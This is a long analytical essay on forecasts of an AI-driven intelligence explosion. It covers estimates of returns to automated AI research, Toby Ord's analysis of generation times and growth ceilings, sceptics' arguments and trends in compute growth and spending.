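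The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because every entry in the table scales with it. If handing research over to AI immediately made it eight times faster, ten doublings would take about 9, 15 or 30 months. Even the path that slows down would give a thousandfold improvement in two and a half years. In a similar example from Eth and Davidson, with returns of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, efficiency improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this is roughly what AI now gains each year from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

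A large initial jump is plausible because the AI workforce could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives 20 million researcher-days per day, compared with only thousands of researchers employed at leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

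That estimate assumes expert-level AI systems will need no more compute to run than present ones, and it counts compute that OpenAI now uses to serve customers. Eth and Davidson consider a less favourable case, in which the first AI systems to match experts need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, although this workforce would grow as each copy came to need less compute.

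All these calculations start from the point where AI does all of the research. Before that, the tasks left to people slow down the rest. Chan and colleagues think AI's contribution is still below the level needed to start an intelligence explosion, though probably approaching it.

### Cheaper researchers and better researchers

The condition that λ exceeds β depends on the assumption that doubling A doubles research labour. Chan and colleagues justify this assumption separately for reductions in running cost and for gains in capability, because A measures a different thing in each case.

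If all progress consists of reducing the compute needed to run an AI system of given ability, A measures that efficiency. When A doubles, the same K runs twice as many researchers, so L is proportional to A.

If all progress consists of reducing the compute needed to train models, A has the meaning that forecasters usually give it. A developer can use the saved compute to train a more capable model on the same chips. This gives it better AI researchers rather than more of them, and there is no simple way to convert that improvement into an equivalent number of researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, but they call this assumption potentially questionable. It could easily underestimate the gain, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

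Real progress mixes the two, and nobody has found a good way to combine them in a single number. This matters because existing estimates of λ and β for AI mostly come from training costs, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on running costs.

Let m be the number of times research labour doubles each time training efficiency doubles. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(mλ−β), so progress accelerates if mλ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues set m to 1 in both of their cases.

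Davidson and Houlden consider a wider range of values for m. A developer could use more efficient training methods only to make a smaller model that performs as well as the old one. Halving a model's size halves the compute needed to run it. It also halves the compute per piece of training data and, by the usual rule for matching data to model size, halves the amount of data needed, so training takes a quarter of the compute. Two doublings of training efficiency then produce only one doubling of the workforce, and m is 0.5. Other kinds of improvement reduce the compute for training and running a model by the same factor, which makes m 1.

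Davidson and Houlden think a developer would do better to train a more capable model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest an m of about 1.7, and studies of how people's output varies with their ability suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2.

The choice can reverse the conclusion. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so progress accelerates only if m is above 0.72. Improvements that only shrink models would be below that threshold, while improvements in capability would probably exceed it easily. Eth and Davidson argue that capability matters more, because developers tend to adopt the most powerful model available rather than a cheaper version of the previous one.

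### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate λ/β before AI does any research by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort to improve it grew. If efficiency doubles every 9 months while cumulative research effort doubles every 12.6 months, each doubling of effort has produced 1.4 doublings of efficiency.

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates from Epoch AI, which published its analysis as *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* For image recognition, the measure of effort was the number of different people who had published papers in the field. The estimates vary a great deal between fields:

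| Field | Returns to research | Why it may not carry over to AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Measures training cost, not running cost |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures training data, not compute |
| Boolean satisfiability (logic puzzles) | 3.5 | Programs rarely use deep learning |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Programs rarely use deep learning |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs studied don't use deep learning |

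The range for image recognition runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so even the most relevant estimate leaves a real chance that returns are below 1. Counting published authors is also a crude measure of effort, because it misses changes in researchers' quality and the result depends on how the field is defined.

Eth and Davidson raise their best guess to between 1 and 4 to include gains in capability and improvements made after a model's initial training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware stays fixed in their scenario. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at between 30% and 60%, assuming that AI can do all the research, hardware stops growing and people don't intervene.

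Davidson and Houlden start from the same estimate for image recognition and adjust it step by step:

| Adjustment | Returns afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as well as cost | 2.8 |
| Include improvements made after initial training | 4 |
| Remove growth in experimental compute | 3 |
| Remove the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware opens up | 1.7 |
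| Allow for ideas getting harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is for labour alone. Davidson and Houlden give labour and experimental compute equal weight in research effort, so holding experimental compute fixed halves the effective λ, from their median of 0.6 to 0.3. Dividing 0.3 by a β of 0.25 gives returns of 1.2. If both inputs could grow, the returns would be 2.4.

Their range for the returns is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress initially accelerates at about 60%. That probability follows almost directly from the range's width and centre, and the centre depends on adjustments that are mostly educated guesses. For example, the first adjustment doubles the estimate because they set m to 2. If they had used 1.7, the value from small machine-learning experiments, the final figure would be about 1.0, the threshold for acceleration.

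Chan and colleagues use newer estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak and the models misspecified, and they call for experiments to settle the question. Their estimate for OpenAI, which Whitfill and colleagues used in the compute forecast, is 0.95.

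Chan and colleagues average the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If A initially doubles every 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. At that pace, what is now a year of progress would take about five weeks. Unlike Davidson and Houlden, they assume no initial jump, so all of the speed-up comes from the loop.

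However, a λ of 1.40 is hard to accept at face value. It means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas duplicated work should make λ less than 1. One possible explanation is that compute grew alongside the number of researchers, and some of the progress attributed to researchers was made possible by the added compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias the estimated returns upward.

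If λ were 0.6 and the returns stayed at 1.39, β would be about 0.43, and the same tenfold rise would also take longer, about 37 months instead of 17. Progress would still accelerate, but people would have about twice as long to notice and respond.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* identifies two errors in some earlier analyses. They underestimated how fast software was improving, and correcting that makes an intelligence explosion more likely. They also overlooked methods that pay off mainly at large scale, and correcting that makes an explosion less likely, because such methods might be hard to find on a fixed stock of chips. Whether labour can make up for a lack of experimental compute is still unsettled. Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from two versions of the same model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*.

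These estimates make accelerating progress a serious possibility, but they can't show that it is the likely result. Most central values are above 1, though most ranges extend below it. The estimates also describe human research communities growing at ordinary rates, while the forecasts apply them to a workforce that could grow a hundredfold within months or years.

### How much progress could fit into a year

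Davidson and Houlden turn their estimates into a forecast by running many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. They hold compute constant and start at the point where AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That multiplies research labour by 900.

Davidson and Houlden don't expect research to go 900 times faster, because the copies would duplicate some work and have to share the same chips for experiments. In their model, the extra speed makes progress 5.5 times faster and the extra copies make it another 2.8 times faster, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers' answers to a survey question about the same scenario implied about 10. Other methods gave higher figures. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because less capable AI systems would already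 have found some of the easy improvements.

Their model also needs a limit on software, because without one any run in which progress accelerates would reach infinity. They assume that the returns to research fall by the same amount with each doubling of software and reach zero at the limit. To guess how far away the limit is, they compare AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, and they suppose that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10²⁸. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times more efficient.

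They think AI could go well beyond that, because the brain learns from relatively little data, much of it irrelevant to any particular job, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. In total, they think training efficiency could improve by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶, which is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold growth in effective compute per year.

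The simulations give these probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Achieved within one year | Achieved within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means the combined gains from compute and software in a recent year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of those gains to each, so with compute fixed, three years of overall progress would require six years' worth of software gains.

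The loop contributes less to these results than one might expect. With every parameter at its median, the two exponents differ by only 0.05, so the second doubling takes 97% as long as the first. Returns fall below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, and by then the pace has risen by less than a fifth. Following their rule for a full year gives about 26 doublings of software, compared with four in a normal year. Those 26 doublings amount to a little over three years of overall progress. A constant eightfold pace would give 32 doublings.

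Making three years of progress in one year mainly requires a large initial jump, which depends on how well AI labour can make up for fixed experimental compute. It doesn't require the returns to stay above 1. Making ten years of progress in one year also requires high returns and a distant limit.

The limit is the least certain part of the model. Efficiency gains on this scale have no precedent. The largest historical example Davidson and Houlden give is a hundredfold improvement in about three years, for GPT-2. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors agreed that the limit is much more uncertain than the simulations assumed. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

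Davidson and Houlden also tried starting from present-day AI and letting its contribution to research grow over five years. The chance of compressing ten years of progress into one rose from 17% in the main version to 32%. They suspect it rose because they assumed higher returns and a more distant limit for the earlier starting point. They describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

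### The time it takes to train a new model

In the equations, A improves continuously, as if each discovery immediately made every AI researcher more productive. But a discovery about training helps only after a developer trains a new model with it, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. If each generation of AI takes three months to train and can improve on the last by only a limited amount, progress can't keep accelerating, no matter how many researchers there are.

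Eth and Davidson reply that developers choose how long to train, and that rapid progress would push them towards shorter runs because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was ready. Better algorithms also make shorter runs possible. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

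If each run takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, the total time is finite even for an unlimited number of runs. With a first run of two months, it is:

total time = 2 months ÷ (1 − k)

Here k is the length of each run divided by the length of the one before. If k is 0.9, all the runs together take 20 months, and if k is 0.75, they take eight. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion instead of preventing it. Using a separate model, Davidson estimates that training time would make the period between full automation and strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long.

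The reply works only if training runs can keep getting shorter. With k at 0.75, the tenth run would last less than five days and the twentieth about six hours. Eventually the steps that must happen in sequence will set a minimum length. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how the time between rounds of research affects the outcome. Developers might partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model or building better tools around it, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far those methods can go.

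An efficiency gain used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model more capable. Eth and Davidson accept that keeping the returns above 1 might leave too little of the gain to shorten each run. Davidson and Houlden include this trade-off in a variant of their simulation, where training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it now takes six, because one is used to speed up training.

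Their probabilities barely changed. The chance of compressing three years of progress into one moved by only a percentage point, partly because the trade-off also works in reverse. When progress slows, developers can train for longer, which softens the slowdown. The variant assumes that developers can always shorten a run by improving their software, so it doesn't cover the case where training time reaches a fixed minimum.

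## The view that any speed-up will be limited

Almost everyone who models an intelligence explosion expects capability to remain finite, but they disagree about how soon acceleration would stop and how much progress would come first. Some who expect an early stop point out that AI systems improve in rounds, and that there is a limit to how short a round can get. Others think that better AI adds too little to research for the acceleration to sustain itself.

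Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, develops the argument about rounds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He focuses on the most explosive cases and asks what would have to be true for them to happen.

### Growth that keeps accelerating but stays finite

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the research equation makes the speed of improvement proportional to a fixed power of A. With that equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this follows from the choice of a power and not from acceleration as such. A different equation accelerates without ever reaching infinity:

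dA/dt = A × log A

Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of log A. This rises without limit as A rises, so growth is super-exponential. But the logarithm rises slowly enough that A stays finite at every date, squaring itself at regular intervals. If A starts at 2 and the interval is a year, A goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4 billion after five years.

The doublings get shorter, but not fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The first takes a year, the second seven months and the hundredth about five days. A thousand doublings take ten years, and a million take twenty. In the singular growth of the research equation, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so all of them fit into a finite time.

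Ord's general test adds up the time needed for each small gain in A. If f(A) is the speed of improvement at level A, then:

time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A)

Growth is singular if the integral from the starting level to infinity is finite. The integral is finite when f(A) is A to the power 1.001, but not when f(A) is A × log A.

A growth rate of A × log A could describe a population of A AI researchers who each benefit slightly from the others' work, so that output per researcher rises with the logarithm of their number. Ord later found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same equation for a similar reason. Still, few equations fall between exponential and singular growth, and duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find could easily push the growth rate out of that range. Ord would consider this case minor if improvement were really continuous.

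### Generation time

Improvement comes in steps, because an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. The time each step takes, called the generation time, could be decades for a new way of making chips, months for a better training method, or seconds for a change to the software around a model.

Suppose A starts at 1 and improves at a speed of A². If improvement is continuous, A reaches infinity at time 1. If instead each turn of the loop takes one unit of time and adds A², A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is very fast, but it can't produce a singularity, however much each turn adds, because only a finite number of turns come before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the turns get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

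Ord proves that growth in steps is singular if and only if it meets two conditions. The lengths of all the turns must add up to a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. The improvements must also add up to more than any finite level, which is the boundlessness condition. Turns of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a month and so on meet the Zeno condition because they take two months in total. Turns of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a month and so on don't, because their total grows without limit.

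Exceeding one condition can't make up for missing the other. Ord gives two extreme examples, which are easier to compare with A starting at 1 and time in months:

| Length of the nth turn | Effect of each turn | What happens to A | Singular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | Multiplies A by 2^A | Passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in just over two months | No |
| 1/n^1.01 | Adds 1/n | Takes almost nine months to reach 10, and reaches infinity after about 101 months | Yes |

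The theorem is therefore of very little use for predicting how much progress the next few years will bring, but it does identify generation time as the quantity to watch. A falling doubling time doesn't show that a singularity is coming, because doubling time also falls when generations stay the same length but bring ever larger gains. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning.

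The theorem also weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from estimates of λ and β. Whether growth is singular depends on what happens at every future level of A, while the estimates come from a limited range of past levels. Ord would therefore count returns above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion. For example, if monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten points a month, A would never become infinite, even though the first few months might look like the start of a singularity.

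### A floor under Solomonoff's doublings

Ord uses a simple example of shrinking generation times that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems then do all the work of improving computers. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers are too, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on, so all the doublings together take four years.

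The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a singularity doesn't require speed to double with each generation. Ord reports that one still occurs if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because people or machines still have to build and test the new hardware. The table gives the length of each doubling and the total time elapsed when it ends.

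| Doubling | Length, no floor | Ends after | Length, one-month floor | Ends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 12 months | 36 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 42 months | 6 months | 42 months |
| 4th | 3 months | 45 months | 3 months | 45 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 46.5 months | 1.5 months | 46.5 months |
| 6th | 0.75 months | 47.25 months | 1 month | 47.5 months |
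| 10th | 1.4 days | 47.95 months | 1 month | 51.5 months |
| 20th | 2 minutes | just under 48 months | 1 month | 61.5 months |

The two paths are identical for almost four years. At 48 months, speed is infinite without the floor and 64 times its starting level with it. From then on, speed with the floor grows exponentially, by a factor of 4,096 a year. At 60 months, it is about 262,000 times its starting level.

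If the doubling time could not fall below three months, roughly the length of a training run, growth would be limited to 16-fold a year and the five-year gain would fall to 512-fold. Practical forecasts therefore depend much more on the minimum doubling time than on whether growth would become infinite in a finite time without that limit.

In this example each generation brings exactly one doubling, so a minimum generation time is also a minimum doubling time. AI research might not work that way. If λ is larger than β, the percentage gain from each generation rises with A under the research equation, so growth would stay super-exponential even with a fixed generation time. Growth becomes exponential only if something also limits how much one generation can improve on the last. Ord finds it plausible that each generation would improve A by a fixed proportion, but doesn't derive this from evidence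 about research.

### From steepening to plateau

On that assumption, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. It begins with the familiar exponential growth at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards a minimum set by machine speed, and the curve steepens. Once they reach it, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, improvements run out and the curve flattens.

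Only the steepening phase is super-exponential, and even there the growth rate rises more slowly towards the end. A forecaster who fitted that phase with a curve that reaches infinity in finite time might match the data well and still predict later growth badly.

Ord names six ceilings that could set the height of the plateau:

| Ceiling | Why progress might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and may be unable to predict a chaotic system |
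| Resources | The solar system has only one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same compute |
| Training data | Existing data leaves out much that people know but rarely put into words |
| The starting system | Flaws in the first AI system may stall progress before it reaches any other ceiling |

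Most of these could stop an explosion well below the limits of intelligence itself, and two explosions could end at different levels. But a ceiling limits a forecast only if it is close. Davidson and Houlden guessed that software could make training between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient. If efficiency doubled every month, it would reach the lower limit in 20 months and the higher one in 53 months. If it doubled every three months, it would take 5 to 13 years.

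Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve. *From AGI to ASI* examines what could slow AI progress after it reaches human level. Good training data could run out, although they think AI systems might replace it with data from their own activity. More advanced systems might need far more compute to run, which would offset some of the gains in efficiency. Current methods might reach their limits by the end of the decade, but a switch to new methods is one of the four routes to superintelligence they consider.

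Genewein and colleagues are most uncertain about how much efficiency gains increase capability. If capability is proportional to effective compute, both grow exponentially together, but if each equal step in capability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in effective compute brings only linear growth in capability. They say nobody knows when such frictions will take hold in automated AI research, and they recommend tracking them.

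### How the measure changes the shape

Whether two steps in capability are equal depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess engines have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. If an engine gains 400 points a decade, its rating grows linearly while its odds of winning grow exponentially. Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is natural.

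The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 needn't be the same gain as a rise from 85 to 100. The essay also warns that a shared flaw in measurement might explain why both the index and the time horizon have accelerated since 2024. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

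Some arguments for diminishing returns also depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, assumes that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence at time T is then roughly T × log T, which is barely faster than linear. The post calls it plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns of the kind seen in chess. But if "intelligence" here means something like an Elo rating, the same progress makes the odds of winning grow roughly as T^T, which is faster than any exponential.

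It isn't singular on either scale. More generally, if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm, and switching between the two therefore can't create or remove a singularity. Switching to a measure with a maximum can remove one. For example, if a system's error rate falls to zero on a certain date, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100%.

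METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes, so an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of computer task that METR tests. A system could achieve that and still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas. Kwa and colleagues were right that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, but Ord shows that a system with an infinite horizon need not be generally intelligent. An infinite horizon in a forecast therefore doesn't imply superintelligence.

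### Why sceptics expect the gains to fade

The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback loop is strong enough to produce an intelligence explosion of any kind. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. Naam calls the estimate tentative and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

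This estimate puts the loop's strength at between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is the strength at which the loop sustains itself. The central estimates of λ/β for AI in the last section ranged from 0.95 to 1.9, but they assume that doubling A doubles research labour. Evidence in Naam (2026) suggests that extra AI activity produces much less extra research than that. For example, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold while each researcher ran only 60% more experiments, or about 7% more for each doubling of tokens.

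This is a good reason not to convert tokens directly into researchers the way Chan and colleagues did, but it is weaker evidence that AI labour adds little. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips are available to run them, and counting experiments misses any improvement in how well researchers choose and design them.

A loop that can't sustain itself may still speed up research. Suppose the compute that runs AI researchers grows steadily and λ/β is below 1. In the research equation, the feedback from A to research labour then multiplies the long-run growth rate of A by:

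1 ÷ (1 − λ/β)

At Naam's values of 0.1 to 0.2, growth is 11% to 25% faster than it would be if the AI researchers never improved. At 0.5 it is twice as fast, and at Ho and Whitfill's 0.95 for OpenAI it is 20 times as fast, though growth would take years to speed up that much. All of these values are below the threshold at which the loop sustains itself, so a forecaster who asks only whether it can do so will miss how much growth speeds up.

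Naam also argues that running more agents in parallel helps solve many problems quickly but does much less for harder ones, and that the gains may stop altogether. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, similarly expects more agents and compute to bring more loss and repetition. The research equation accounts for duplicated work through λ, but it treats λ as constant, so every doubling of effort is worth the same. If λ falls as the workforce grows, estimates based on human research communities will overstate what millions of copies of one model can do.

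That is a serious problem for forecasts of an explosion, since nobody has measured λ for a workforce of that size. In September 2026, however, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. A large group can evidently solve some very hard problems, although the result doesn't show how far a hundred agents would have got.

Mathematics may also be a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that recent gains are concentrated in tasks that can be checked this way and needn't extend to everything AI research requires. Salvaggio describes a test in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents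 could build the software for experiments, but they didn't use feedback well or abandon approaches that were clearly failing.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is checkable enough. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he suggests measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also helped run a study of initial training from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

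The study suggests that AI could automate a good part of recent progress without a major conceptual leap. It doesn't answer Salvaggio's point about agents that persist with failing ideas, because a researcher can use a good measure of success to learn whether an idea worked, but not what to try next. Patel still expects AI researchers to make the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, in one year.

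Another argument for a limited speed-up is that AI progress is becoming more expensive. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Most forecasters who expect an explosion agree, but in Chan and colleagues' model progress accelerates anyway because λ is higher than β. Higher costs count against an explosion only if they grow faster than AI's contribution to research.

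### How large a limited speed-up could be

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every task that someone can clearly specify. People would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. He notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster.

A human bottleneck limits the speed-up, but the speed-up can still be large. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, research becomes about ten times faster when people keep a tenth of the work and about twice as fast when they keep half. Narayanan's software example suggests that the share left to people may be larger than it looks, at least at first.

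Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even if the curve otherwise kept its shape. Each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace. The long-run doubling time of METR's time horizon would fall from 196 days to about 20, and the horizon would go from 16 hours to a full working year in four and a half months instead of almost four years. Safety research, decisions within companies and public understanding probably wouldn't speed up as much. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, so there would be fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of intermediate systems.

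Large changes could come even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten.

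## Whether compute growth will slow, and which compute matters

Whitfill and colleagues tied capability growth to a single rate of compute growth. But the compute used in a final training run, the compute a company has for all its research, and the world's stock of AI chips have grown at different rates. A chip shortage would also affect them at different times.

### Three growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers used more chips, better chips and longer training runs. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The trend is less certain for recent models because data on how closed models were trained is scarce after early 2025.

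OpenAI offers the clearest view of a company's total compute because it has disclosed how much power its data centres can draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. By this measure, OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, or about fourfold a year.

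But this total includes compute used to serve customers, which made up a growing share. In 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $6.8 billion compute budget on research and development (R&D). In 2025 the split was roughly even. OpenAI's R&D compute therefore grew only about threefold in 2025, while its total compute grew 4.5-fold. Its spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI. Since a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, this also implies that R&D compute grew a little under threefold.

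The world's stock of AI chips tripled during 2025, reaching the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total includes chips that manufacturers have delivered, including some not yet running, and does not subtract old chips taken out of service. A later estimate, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year.

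| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× (4× to 6×) | Since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4× | End of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute | About 3× | 2024 to 2025 |
| World stock of AI chips | 3× | 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |

The last row already shows a slowdown from 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Sales of other chips are growing quickly. The total computing power of the TPUs, Google-designed AI chips, that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

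### Why bigger investments take longer

The best-developed argument for a slowdown is Epoch AI's 2025 argument about lead times, the time between planning a new model and deploying it. Investors don't know how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they are unlikely to pay for it all at once. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. A more likely path is to increase investment perhaps tenfold, sell the resulting products, and then decide whether to go further.

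Lead times also tend to grow with the size of the investment:

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
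| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035, so the dollar value of its compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year on average. If chips kept improving at their recent pace, the number of operations those dollars buy would grow about 2.3-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. On a logarithmic chart, the slope would be about 30% shallower, a milder slowdown than the halving Whitfill and colleagues considered.

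Lead times can shrink. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have all the money. Epoch AI accepts that a tenfold increase might add only four months to lead times. It doubts that builders can shorten lead times enough to prevent a slowdown, but acknowledges there is little evidence on how much time extra spending can save.

The length of training runs is another limit on training compute. Leading developers have made their runs about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. On the current trend, runs would reach that length in about 2027. Without the gain from longer runs, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers made up the difference by putting more chips into each run.

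### The argument after a year of spending

So far, the leading companies' compute spending has sped up. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending is growing faster, at about fourfold a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

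Investors have evidently been less cautious than the lead-time argument assumed, and they have some reason for confidence. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of feedback, in which more capable AI produces more economic output, which pays for more compute.

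Construction may also be going faster than expected. In 2025, Epoch AI cited late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion data centre. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures put the site at 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest data centre now known.

However, a company can increase its compute quickly by taking a larger share of the chips that already exist. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Deals like this let Anthropic add compute without new chip factories, but they can't continue indefinitely.

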